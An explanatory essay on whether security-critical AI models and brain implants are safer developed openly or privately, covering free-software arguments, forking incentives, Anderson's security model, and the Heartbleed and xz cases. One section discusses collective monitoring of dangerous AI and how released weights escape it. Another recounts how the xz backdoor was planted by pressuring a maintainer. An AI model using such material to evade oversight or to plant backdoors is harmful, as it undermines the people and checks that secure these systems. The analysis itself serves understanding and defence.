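# Open or Proprietary Development of Security-Critical AI and Neurotechnology

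## What open and closed mean for AI models and brain interfaces

Developers of software, AI models and medical devices can publish how their products work or keep that information private. This choice matters most for security-critical systems, which could gravely harm their users or other people if compromised. These include brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which RAND's *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes as systems that measure brain activity, translate it into useful outputs and in some cases alter it by stimulation. AI models now do much of the translation, so a person with an implanted BCI depends on both the device and the AI model, and may be unable to inspect either.

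Noland Arbaugh, who has been paralysed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, is the best-known user. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, a coin-sized device sends the signals wirelessly to a computer, and software turns them into cursor movements. In Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip*, Arbaugh says he cannot feel the hardware.

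He can see only that the cursor goes where he meant it to go. If the maker keeps the system closed, someone in his position cannot independently check what else the implant transmits, whether an update has changed the model that interprets his intentions, or who keeps the recordings. Publishing the implant's code and that model for anyone to examine could make him safer, or it could mostly help people who want to attack him.

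### Open source, proprietary and source-available

Open source software comes with a licence that lets anyone read it, run it, change it and pass it on. Much of the idea goes back to Richard Stallman, the programmer who started the Free Software Foundation in the 1980s, and to the four freedoms by which the foundation defines free software. *Why rationalists should care (more) about free software*, an undated essay that carries the idea over to brain implants and mind uploading, paraphrases them. In slightly different words, they are the freedoms to

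- run the program however one likes;
- study its source code and adapt it to one's own purposes;
- hand on copies of the original;
- hand on copies of one's modified version.

"Free" here refers to liberty, so a developer may still charge money. The freedoms allow users to fork a project, which means copying the code and continuing the project independently if they disagree with the people who run it. The freedoms also apply to hardware, for which the developer publishes circuit diagrams and manufacturing files.

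The owner of proprietary (or closed) technology keeps its inner workings private and reserves the right to modify them. Much software falls between open and closed. Outsiders may read "source available" code, for example, but the licence may forbid them to run, change or share it. This matters for security because outsiders can find a flaw by reading the code, but they need the other permissions to repair it and give the repair to other users.

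### What an AI developer can publish

An AI model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads a program. Because no single source code determines what the model does, its developer must make several separate decisions about what to release.

Anyone with the weights and strong enough computers can run the model privately and train it further. The training code records the procedure that produced the weights. Outsiders need the training data to check it for private, biased or deliberately planted material, and to rebuild the model, which also takes the code and a great deal of computing power. Evaluation results are the scores from the developer's own tests of ability and safety, and closed companies publish many of these too.

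| Model | Weights | Training code | Training data | Evaluation results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) | published | published | published | published, with code to repeat the tests |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | published | mostly withheld | withheld | published |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | published | withheld | withheld | published |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | withheld | withheld | withheld | published in part |
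| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | withheld | withheld | withheld | published in part |

OLMo, which a non-profit institute in Seattle builds for research, is fully open. Kimi and gpt-oss are open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the material used to train them is private. Claude and GPT-6 Astra are closed, and each runs on servers its company controls. Customers reach them through an app or an API, which takes in text and returns the model's answer.

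People often call open-weight models "open source". *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a breakout period for "open source AI", but its examples, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, are open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open source licences, took a middle position in its 2024 definition of open source AI, which requires the weights, the code and a detailed description of the training data, but not the data itself.

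Even the weights can come with conditions. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a large table of models, lists Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss-120b as having unrestricted open weights. It lists Google's Gemma 4 and the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking under "restricted use", and an older Chinese model, Baichuan-7B, under non-commercial use only. The same company can make both open and closed models, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss and GPT-5. Epoch's table marks its entry on the training computation of gpt-oss-120b as "confident" and the one for GPT-5 as "speculative", a small example of how much less outsiders know about a closed model than an open one from the same company.

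### The layers of a brain interface

A BCI is a chain of parts, often from different makers, and each can be open or closed.

- The electrodes pick up the signal. Neuralink's threads enter the brain tissue, while other designs lie on its surface or, as Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, describe, inside a cerebral vein. Opening this layer means publishing designs and materials, which helps researchers and rival makers far more than it helps a patient, who cannot swap electrodes without surgery.
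- The firmware is the program stored in the implant. It governs how the device samples the electrodes, what it filters out and what it transmits, so anyone who wants to know what leaves the skull has to start here.
- The decoder turns signals into intended movements or words. It is usually a trained model with its own weights, training code and training data, so the whole scale for AI models applies to it again.
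- The applications act on the decoder's output. They may move a cursor, type a sentence or, in the NEO implant that People's Daily Online's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use* describes, inflate a glove that closes the user's hand around a cup.
- The neural data consists of the recordings and whatever someone can infer from them. Mondaq's *Neurodata On The Regulatory Radar* counts both as "neurodata".

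Parts of a brain interface can differ in how open they are. Casey Harrell, a man with the paralysing disease ALS, uses one at home. According to UC Davis Health (2026), its algorithms translate his neural signals into text and also let him control a cursor. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reports that the electrode arrays come from an outside company, Blackrock Neurotech, while the decoding runs on a software platform named BRAND. Calling the whole system open or closed would therefore be uninformative. If the decoder were published, for instance, Harrell's doctors could check how signals become words, but they still couldn't see what the firmware sends elsewhere.

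Ordinary computers have the same problem. The free-software essay concedes that it is currently almost impossible to get a computer whose software is all free, down to the firmware.

Neural data needs separate treatment because openness can mean two different things there. One is publication. *LightBeam* (2026) notes that researchers have placed recordings from two speech-implant studies on Dryad, a public repository. *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?* (2026) describes the release with more sessions, which holds 10,948 sentences that a participant known as T15 attempted to speak over 45 sessions while 256 electrodes recorded from the speech motor cortex. The organisers hold back the correct sentences for 1,450 of these trials so that outside teams can build their own decoders and compare them fairly. The release has been productive, but it also makes one person's brain recordings permanently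 public.

The other meaning of "open" is that people can access the data from their own brains. Entrevue's *Brain implants in trials* summarises recommendations from the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of former trial participants. The coalition says participants should have free and unrestricted access to their own data at any time, and no confidentiality agreement should stop them from showing it to their doctor. A patient could have this access while the public has none, and the reverse is also possible, at least in theory.

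### Secure against whom

Whether an implant is "secure" depends on which adversary it has to withstand. A third-party threat comes from outsiders, such as a criminal who intercepts the wireless link or steals recordings from a company's servers. A first-party threat comes from the system's maker or operator, who could sell the recordings, tune the decoder to favour their own products, or stop supporting the device.

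Brain implant users can be harmed without anyone acting maliciously. Entrevue recounts the case of Rita Leggett, an Australian woman who lost her epilepsy implant against her will after its manufacturer went bankrupt, which no defence against hackers would have prevented.

The same security measure can keep outsiders from tampering with a device and give its maker control over it. Suppose an implant accepts only software with a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. A thief without the key cannot install a malicious decoder. But if the company alone holds the key, the patient cannot install a different decoder either, and has to accept whatever the company signs. The free-software essay makes this point about phones and game consoles that run only vendor-approved programs, and says the question is "who holds the keys to the locks". A patient who could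 choose which keys the device trusts would have the same protection from thieves and more protection from the company, but would have to manage the keys competently. The essay acknowledges that most people do not yet have good tools for this.

Who operates an AI model depends on where it runs. Someone who uses a closed model through an API sends every question to the company, which can record the questions and change the model at any time. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer removes the company as operator, but the company is still the maker, and the model keeps whatever habits it learned in training. Neither term covers a user who turns a model against other people, and that danger is central to the dispute over publishing weights.

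### Where things stand in late 2026

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it measured the lag from the most recent date on which the leading model overall was not significantly better than that day's top open-weight model. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher increased the lag to six months. The gap in score averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

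An earlier estimate from the same institute, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap does not appear to be closing. The true gap is probably wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading laboratories do not always release their strongest models. The LessWrong forum post *how far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The May figure is still the latest general estimate in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, and it predates GPT-6 Astra. Narrower comparisons from the autumn give longer lags, including about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

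Few people have an implanted BCI, and counts vary with the criteria used. Xing and colleagues cite one review of long-term trials between 1998 and 2023 that found 67 implanted participants, and another with broader criteria that found 214 patients. The number has grown quickly since then. Neuralink claims more than 30 participants to date, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Silverman also reports US approval for a pivotal trial, a later stage of testing whose results could support a request to market the implant, which is still experimental. In China about 120 people, across several teams and devices, have had an implant for over a month and still carry it, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site. Together these make at least 150 people, not counting other companies and the university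 programmes, so a total in the low hundreds seems a fair guess. Almost all of these people are in trials. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported the first implantation of a commercially approved device only in July.

Advocates of open development argue that when people depend on an AI model or implant for their safety or thinking, whoever controls it has power over them. In their view, that power stays in check only if outsiders can inspect the system, change it and maintain it without its maker. They conclude that communities that put security first should build such technology in the open, instead of leaving it to closed or venture-funded firms.

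## The case for open development, step by step

The argument for open development took shape over four decades. *Why rationalists should care (more) about free software* traces Richard Stallman's views on proprietary software to a bad printer driver he got in the early 1980s. In 1983 he announced GNU, an operating system whose code users could read and edit. He resigned from the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology so that the university would have no legal excuse to stop him from giving GNU away. *Source code is not enough* (2022) quotes the original wording of the four freedoms, which says users can change a program "so it does your computing as you wish". Most of the later argument follows from this view that the computing belongs to the user, whoever wrote the program.

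Richard Acton wrote the essay that extends Stallman's ideas to brain implants. He posted it in January 2022 on the forum LessWrong, where he goes by RichardJActon and describes himself as a PhD student who studies ageing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, reached a similar position out of concern about inequality. He published *I support it only if it's open source* in August 2025 and another essay on the subject in September.

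None of them sets the argument out in numbered steps, but their reasoning fits together roughly like this:

1. Whoever controls a device can influence the thinking that people hand over to it.
2. The right to fork a project commits its makers in advance not to abuse its users.
3. Openness prevents lock-in, and it lets more people produce a technology as well as use it.
4. A proprietary system can be secure, but it cannot give people who distrust each other common knowledge that it is secure.
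5. So when people's safety or thinking depends on an AI model or an implant, its makers should develop it in the open.

Advocates usually want open development specifically by communities that put security first. The premises don't support that preference, because they only describe what an open licence allows, and a careless community could publish its code under the same licence. The preference needs separate evidence about who actually maintains open code.

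### Control of a device gives influence over thinking

People already keep much of their memory and reasoning outside their heads. Acton asks his readers how many phone numbers they know, how good their mental arithmetic is, and whether they would notice if somebody subtly edited their old chats with friends. He thinks the brain is fairly safe for now, because nobody understands it well enough to interfere with it reliably. A phone lacks that protection, so whoever controls its software can affect what its owner sees and remembers. This is dangerous if their interests differ from the owner's.

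More is at stake with an implant. If someone slightly biased the algorithms that Casey Harrell uses to speak, other people would misunderstand him, and he might have to use the same system to correct them.

One LessWrong reader replied that social relationships, the media and government limit freedom of thought much more than proprietary software does. Acton answered that all three increasingly act through software. His example was g0v, a movement of civic hackers who work with open government software and data. They made budgets easier to inspect and tax forms easier to file, and helped people find shops with face masks in stock. Officials then adopted some of the improvements because their own versions looked so bad by comparison. The reader was not convinced, arguing that budgets and mask stocks are mostly a matter of access to data.

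The reader's objection is probably right for most people, who could put the phone down and think much as before. But it weakens as people become more dependent on the technology, and it barely applies to someone who cannot speak without a decoder.

Even if a decoder is open source, a company that runs it on its own servers can change that copy, and the patient may never find out. Acton therefore also wants "freedom of compute", the right of people who buy a computer to run whatever they like on it. He wants constitutions to protect this right alongside freedom of speech.

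### An uploaded mind on someone else's computer

Acton's most extreme case is hypothetical: a human mind scanned and run as a program. He puts it at the far end of a scale that also includes today's phones and implants. One reader pointed out that an uploaded person would hardly want other people to be free to run, copy and modify them. Acton replied that the scan should be private and only the software that runs it should be open.

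Even that would leave an uploaded person at the mercy of whoever owns the computer. In *Secure homes for digital people*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) worked out how such a person might stay safe even if an adversary had their code. He wanted to guarantee them control over their surroundings and to stop anyone from copying them or resetting them to an earlier state without permission.

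He starts by giving the person a virtual home, a simple program that lets them decide what they see and hear and whom they talk to. He then applies indistinguishability obfuscation to the person and the home together. This cryptographic technique scrambles a program so that it still runs but outsiders cannot read or usefully alter its workings. For a long-running program, it is enough to scramble a small controller that holds a secret key. At each step the controller

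- checks the signature on the person's saved state;
- decrypts the state and applies the new input;
- encrypts and signs the result, ready for the next step.

The operator of the computer only ever handles the encrypted version.

Christiano estimates that obfuscation would slow computation by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. At ten billion, one second of thought would take more than 300 years. He hopes to do most of the computation with faster methods, such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. He guesses that homomorphic encryption alone might eventually slow computation by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With further tricks, he would not be surprised by a total slowdown of only a factor of two, but he also finds 10,000 plausible. Even then, a flaw in the home's software could let an attacker in, or someone could talk the person into giving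 up their code.

Resetting is harder to prevent. An attacker could save a snapshot of the person and try a billion approaches on it until one produced the desired answer. Christiano's simplest defence is a small tamper-resistant chip with a secret key and a counter. The chip signs each input together with the current count, then increases the count by one. The controller rejects any input without the right signature. If an attacker restores the person to step 5 when the chip has reached step 9, the chip will never sign a new input for step 5, so the attacker can only replay what already happened.

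Christiano also describes a version for simpler devices that each hold two secrets and reveal only one. The controller turns every input into a string of 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret the operator must extract from one of 100 devices. A second input at the same step would produce a different string, so the operator would need both secrets from at least one device. Another version uses quantum computers, and he gives its basic idea at least 85% odds of working.

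The two chip-based versions still require trusting someone outside to make the chips properly, and he calls that trust "the real critical ingredient". The comments on *Secure homes for digital people* describe physical control of one's own hardware as "plan A", but predict that most digital people would live packed together on other people's infrastructure and rely mostly on ordinary trust. This supports Acton's first premise but weakens the step from that premise to open source. Publishing the code lets an uploaded person check the program, but they also need either control of the machine or good reason to trust its owner.

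### Forking as a promise to users

Acton reads Stallman's case, which is often presented as a moral one, as a point about incentives. A company that owns its code can promise to treat users well and later change its mind. A free software project has given up some of its power to do so, because users who feel cheated can fork it and take the revenue with them. Game theorists call this a pre-commitment, which means giving up an option in advance so that others can rely on you.

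Suppose, for example, that a user would lose 100 units of value by leaving a product. The maker can then take up to 100 units of value from that user, through higher prices, advertising or the sale of their data, before the user would be better off leaving. Say 20 of the 100 units come from the trouble of moving, 20 from losing the code, and 60 from losing everything else that makes the product work.

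| What the user loses by leaving | Closed product | Fork that copies everything | Fork that copies only the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and trouble of moving | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The code | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Data, computing power and expertise | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Most abuse the user will tolerate | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The right to fork reduces the maker's room for abuse from 100 to 20 if the fork can copy everything, but only to 80 if it can copy just the code.

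The LessWrong reader who doubted that proprietary software limits freedom of thought argued that the second case is the usual one. The source code of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, would have been useless to this reader without a supercomputer. A copy of a system's code also doesn't include the people who know how to maintain it, and source code is only a fraction of the capital a company controls. The reader thought that letting a competitor fork Facebook's entire user base could be far more powerful, but was not sure it would be good. Acton agreed that data raises problems of its own. He asked for open file formats and the right to move one's data between programs, which would reduce the 60 in the example, but not to zero.

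This objection seems right to me for large AI models and for services whose value comes from their users, which together make up much of the technology people worry about. A small program that runs on its owner's computer is closer to the middle column.

The threat also depends on someone being willing to make the fork. Suppose, again with invented figures, that setting one up and maintaining it costs 50,000 units. Split among a million users, that is 0.05 each, and the threat is credible. If there are only 200 users, each would have to pay 250, which is more than the 100 they would lose by abandoning the product. They would not pay for the fork, so the maker's limit goes back to 100. Only a few hundred people have an implanted BCI, across several incompatible devices, so they are much closer to the 200-user case unless a charity, hospital or government covers the cost.

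Users also have to notice abuse before they can respond to it. A closed program that secretly records its users can exceed any of these limits. The freedom to read the code supports the freedom to fork it, because someone who finds the recording function can publish a version without it.

Readers on LessWrong discussed a real case involving colors.js, a small package that many programs used. Its developer had recently uploaded a version that broke those programs. One reader took this as proof that free software does not align developers with users. Another answered that people had forked the package and removed the damaging change, whereas users of a closed program would have had to give in to the developer. The first reader replied that the fork had not hurt the developer, so it deterred nobody. Acton thought the developer had ruined many future job prospects.

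Both readers have a point. The fork repaired the damage quickly, but a pre-commitment is supposed to prevent damage, and it can only do that if the developer has income or a reputation to lose. A quick repair is good enough for a program that colours text, but failures must be prevented in a decoder that a patient relies on for conversation.

Makers who intend to abuse their users rarely publish their code, so open projects might behave better because of who starts them, and forking might have little effect. A patient choosing between two implants doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because the open one is probably the better choice either way. The answer matters a great deal for a government that wants to force reluctant companies to open their products, because only the threat of a fork would restrain those companies.

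### Lock-in, and who gets to produce

Buterin begins with the common complaint that only the rich and powerful will get radical technologies such as life extension and genetic enhancement. He separates this from a second worry, that manufacturers use products against their buyers through data collection, lock-in or hidden side effects. He already has this worry about smart homes, and doesn't think being able to talk to a light bulb is worth streaming his private life to Google or Apple.

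He thinks open source helps with both. If a manufacturer disables a product remotely or goes bankrupt, the owner can repair the product or pay someone else to. Rita Leggett, for example, lost her epilepsy implant when its maker failed. Published designs would have removed one obstacle to keeping it, though she would still have needed someone to supply parts, maintain the software and accept responsibility for her care.

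Buterin distinguishes the fixed cost of inventing something from the marginal cost of making one more. Proprietary products are often expensive because the fixed cost keeps competitors out, even when each unit is cheap to make. He says this is definitely true of drugs. If the design is public, a competitor can skip most of the fixed cost, but somebody still has to pay it the first time, and he admits that an open source requirement rules out many ways of making money.

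He also argues, more unusually, that open designs let people in any country work at every stage of the supply chain. Giving people a finished product, even a very good one, does not teach them to make it, and he regards skill and experience as the most reliable route to lasting prosperity.

The history of free software only partly supports this. *AI as commons*, an article in favour of community-controlled AI, recalls that volunteers in the 1990s hoped the free operating system GNU/Linux would level the playing field. They built much of the infrastructure of today's internet, and free code let a great many people become producers. Yet the same article criticises the fact that a few corporations now dominate AI development. Free code did not prevent this, probably because those companies had the data and computing power that a fork cannot copy.

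### Security that everyone can see

Buterin's September essay argues that proprietary systems cannot provide common knowledge of security among people who distrust each other. He accepts that these systems can be very secure and gives aviation as an example, so his argument does not depend on open code being more secure. Some advocates do claim that it is, and a reader of Acton's essay cited Linus's law, the saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

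Aviation works well partly because the manufacturer, the airline and the passengers all lose if a plane crashes. Nobody can hide a crash, so passengers can judge the system by its record without reading its software.

His other example, the breathalyzer, has neither advantage. The police use it to gather evidence against a driver who wants to avoid conviction, and a false reading looks like a true one. Even if the manufacturer knows the device is accurate, the driver has no reason to believe the manufacturer, because its customer is the police. A court needs the driver, the prosecutor and the public to be able to see that the device works, and to know that the others can see it too.

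The same could happen with an implant. Suppose a paralysed man dictates a will through his implant's decoder, and a disappointed relative claims that the words came from the software rather than from him. The maker could testify that the decoder is reliable, but it has a financial interest in saying so. If the decoder and its test results were public, each side could hire its own expert to examine them.

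"Cannot" is too strong, though. A proprietary maker could let an independent inspector examine the breathalyzer in confidence, and that might be enough if both sides trusted the inspector. The premise therefore depends on how often both sides can find an inspector they trust. Buterin doubts that they often can, so his case for common knowledge rests on the same distrust that leads him to reject gatekeepers.

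Publishing the code is not enough either, because people also need to know that the device in front of them runs the published version. Acton mentions Heads, an open tool that lets computer owners verify the software their machine starts up with. A breathalyzer or implant would need something similar. Buterin adds that developers should ideally publish not only a design but also how they produced it and why they chose its settings. That is a demanding standard for an AI model, because almost no developer of a leading model publishes its training data.

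### "Only if it's open source"

Given these benefits, Buterin suggests that people who fear a technology could make their support conditional on its being open source. They usually think they must choose between building it and stopping it. He is not sure whether this condition would speed up progress or slow it down, since open designs are easier to build on but harder to profit from. He cares more about how it would affect the distribution of power.

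The obvious problem is misuse. Buterin observes that giving everyone nuclear weapons would end nuclear inequality but would almost certainly kill billions of people. He also considers technologies that do harm without malice. If everyone had cheap plastic surgery, people might spend money and risk their health to look better than each other, then get used to the new standard and be no happier.

This suggests the opposite rule, that trustworthy gatekeepers should control dangerous technology, allowing good uses and blocking bad ones, but Buterin doubts that such gatekeepers exist. Many of the riskiest uses are military, and armed forces have a poor record of restraining themselves. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and still ran a large programme on anthrax, smallpox and plague. He also points to finance, where controls meant to prevent abuse have let the countries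 that operate them put pressure on others. Governments usually control the gatekeepers and may have reason to treat their own citizens equally, but no powerful body is responsible for ensuring equal access between countries.

His own advice depends on the kind of danger. If a technology would let everyone harm everyone else, and people would accept it only under central control, he suggests the right answer may be not to develop it. If the main danger is that a few people will use it to dominate the rest, he suggests developing it in the open.

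Buterin defends openness as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. Anyone can check whether a design is public, whereas a complicated system of permissions leaves room for argument about who qualifies. The Soviet example is good evidence that gatekeepers fail, but Buterin offers much less evidence that openness would do better with dangerous technologies. For the worst ones he prefers abstention, which also requires somebody to enforce it.

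### Whether the exceptions remove AI from the argument

Buterin lists a few things he would not push forward, including weapons, superintelligent AI and gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He objects to anyone building superintelligence, including closed laboratories, so his objection does not support keeping advanced AI closed.

Acton is less definite. When a reader raised the danger of giving everyone AI, he said he was open to exceptions in specific areas and might make one for AI if convinced. Another reader thought the essay was mainly about software for brain interfaces and uploaded minds. So neither author clearly argues for publishing the most capable AI models.

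The four premises would not lead them there either, because all four concern the relationship between a maker and its users. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open* discusses an early interview in which Sam Altman defended OpenAI's plan to share its work widely. Altman expected that many AIs would together stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people's decency keeps criminals in check. The article objects that everyone in the debate talks about who will "use" a superhuman intelligence. If nobody can control such a system, a licence to modify it does not help users much.

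One LessWrong reader proposed, as a compromise, that developers publish the part of an AI that keeps it ethical and withhold the part that solves problems. The reader later conceded that the two would be very hard to separate in a language model like GPT-3. Another reader argued that secrecy creates distrust, which leads to more secrecy and splits researchers into ever smaller groups that waste time rediscovering each other's results.

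With these exceptions, the argument for openness covers only some AI. It still applies to the decoder in an implant, or to an assistant that someone uses to remember and plan, because the main danger there is abuse by whoever controls it. It does not support publishing a superintelligent system. The difficult cases are general-purpose models in between, which can serve as a patient's assistant, help a criminal and give other developers a starting point for something stronger. Buterin's advice conflicts for such a model, which could enable both domination by a few and harm by many. If companies build it whether or not he approves, not building it is no longer an option, and what remains is the choice he hoped to avoid, between gatekeepers and general release.

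### Free computing and the monitoring of dangerous AI

A LessWrong reader asked if anyone could reconcile two claims. The first is that people need free software and hardware so that they control the programs that run their lives. The second is that people need collective monitoring so that nobody accidentally creates a dangerous AI.

Stallman's first freedom lets people run a program for any purpose, and Acton would add a constitutional right to do so on their own machines. Both conflict with a monitoring system, which has to let someone else see what those machines are doing and sometimes stop them.

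Buterin's partial answer is that open source does not mean "free for all". He would like researchers to develop geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, in the open. He does not expect this to let individuals redirect rivers or spray chemicals into the atmosphere, because such actions are easy to detect and governments can enforce agreements against them. People can share how a technology works and still have strict rules about its use, as long as someone can detect violations.

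Regulators could monitor the training of very large models without looking at anyone's phone or implant, because that training takes a large data centre they could inspect. A patient could still keep full control of a decoder on a small computer at home. Running or modifying a downloaded model is much harder to detect. This compromise therefore works only while the dangerous step needs a data centre, and publishing a capable model's weights gives the result of that step to people regulators aren't monitoring.

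## Whether public code is more secure than secret code

Buterin's argument about common knowledge of security works even if public code is no safer than secret code. Many advocates, however, claim that public code is safer because more people inspect it. Opponents answer that attackers inspect it too. This debate goes back to the nineteenth century, when it concerned military ciphers.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Linus's law

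In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that an army should assume the enemy knows how its cipher works, so that only the key needs to be secret. An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but to replace the cipher it has to retrain and re-equip everyone who uses it. Similarly, the maker of an implant can issue a new key for its wireless link, but anyone who takes one device apart learns the design of all of them.

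Kerckhoffs said that a system should remain secure if its design is published. People often cite him as if he had shown that publication makes a design safer, but a designer can follow his principle and publish nothing. The principle also covers only the design, not the program that implements it, and a new key does not help if the programmer made a mistake.

The programmer Eric Raymond argued that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow, and called this Linus's law after the creator of Linux. He meant that a large enough group of testers and co-developers will diagnose almost every problem quickly, and the fix will be obvious to someone. He did not claim that every published program attracts such a group. The law also works best for bugs that annoy people, such as crashes, because users complain about them. A security flaw may trouble nobody until an attacker uses it.

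### Anderson's equivalence result

The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson concluded in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under the standard assumptions of software testing, openness helps attackers and defenders equally.

Suppose testers find a particular flaw at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that it survives t hours of testing is exp(−rt), which soon becomes tiny. But a large system has many flaws of very different rarity. Testers remove the common ones first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. The failure rate of the whole system, E, therefore falls much more slowly, roughly as

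E ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with (lower is better). To make the system twice as reliable, testers have to double all the testing done so far.

Part of the proof shows that the failure rate, E, can't exceed N₀/t, where N₀ is the original number of flaws and t is the hours of testing. Suppose developers fix each flaw as soon as it causes a failure, so the number remaining, N, falls by E per hour. The growth of t adds E per hour to Et, which cancels the fall in N. Because E is also declining, the sum N + Et can only fall from its starting value, N₀. N can't be negative, so Et can't exceed N₀. Anderson then argues that Et stays close to a constant, K, over a wide range of testing times.

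Suppose secrecy makes flaws harder to find by a factor of λ. If only the attackers lack the source code, they find flaws at a rate of K/(λt). If the testers also lack it, their t hours of testing are worth only t/λ, which multiplies the rate by λ. The two factors cancel, so the rate is K/t.

If K = 1, t = 1,000 hours and λ = 10, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a flaw in public code. If nobody has the source, the testers have done the equivalent of 100 hours of testing, so someone with the source could find a flaw in about 100 hours. An attacker without it works ten times more slowly and so also needs about 1,000 hours.

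| Situation | Testing, in hours with the source | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the source | 1,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Nobody has the source | 100 | 1,000 hours |
| Testers have the source, attackers do not | 1,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Public release brings ten times as much testing | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody had the source, then attackers obtain it | 100 | 100 hours |

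The third and fourth rows break the symmetry in opposite directions. A company gains a factor of λ if its own testers can read the code and attackers can't. An open project gains the factor by which publication multiplies its useful testing, so open code is more secure if that factor exceeds λ. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. An increase of that size is easy to get for a popular program but hard to get for one that nobody outside the project reads.

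The company's advantage shrinks if most of its testing comes from outsiders without the source. Suppose its staff test for 1,000 hours and its customers for 100,000, again with λ = 10. An attacker then needs about 110,000 hours against the closed product. If everyone had the source, the attacker would need 101,000 hours, so secrecy adds less than a tenth to the time required.

Makers who rely on secrecy alone should worry about the case in the last row. If their testers worked without seeing the code, a single leak makes the system ten times easier to attack.

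### Where the symmetry breaks

Some readers took the theorem to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. Anderson rejected this in a later version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. He meant the result to direct attention to its assumptions: a system has many flaws, the flaws are independent, testers find them at random, and developers fix them as soon as they are found. Real systems violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

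Defenders have to cover everything, but attackers can concentrate on a single spot. Anderson observes that volunteers mostly fix failures that irritate them, so a dull component such as a smartcard driver may get far less attention from the community than from a hostile government.

Attackers have a larger advantage when flaws are hard to find. If a system has a million flaws, and a tester would need a billion hours to find any particular one, an attacker who needs only one flaw will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 of the million flaws, and so will almost certainly have missed the one the attacker found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this that if flaws are independent, fixing one hardly slows attackers down, while announcing it exposes everyone who has not installed the fix, so disclosure could do more harm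 than good.

Secrecy can leave flaws unnoticed for years. The cryptographic processors that protect PINs at cash machines had been around for some 20 years before researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and few people outside the payment industry had paid them any attention. Many more attacks followed, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Implants are also specialised devices whose code few outsiders read.

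Companies may also leave known flaws unfixed. Anderson saw opinion moving towards disclosing flaws after a fixed notice period, because vendors may do little without the threat of publication. Even a deadline does not always work. His team once gave a vendor nine months to fix a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

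Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the open source library that encrypts connections for much of the web. A contributor added it by mistake at the end of 2011, and another developer reviewed and accepted the change. The flaw let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and secret keys. Nobody reported it until 2014, when an engineer at Google and a team at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it independently. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues later estimated that 24% to 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections had been vulnerable.

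OpenSSL was very widely used but had only about one full-time developer. Its Heartbleed bug fairly refutes the idea that important public code automatically gets enough readers. It doesn't show that closed code does better, because nobody knows how many similar mistakes in proprietary products went unreported during the two years before Heartbleed was found.

The flaw in xz was deliberate. xz is a small compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and for years one unpaid developer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful contributions in late 2021. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control, which he did. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have given its owner access to a great many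 servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test and frequently updated versions of Linux.

Openness let a stranger earn a position of trust in xz under a false name, but it also let Freund, who had nothing to do with the project, compare the released files with the public record of the code. His discovery also took a lot of luck. Closed companies face the same kind of attack. In 2020, intruders slipped malicious code into SolarWinds' network management software. Around 18,000 customers installed the affected updates, and about nine months passed before a security firm noticed. Two cases can't settle which model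 is safer, and Anderson's theorem doesn't cover either one because it assumes that flaws are accidental.

### Comparing flaw counts and repair times

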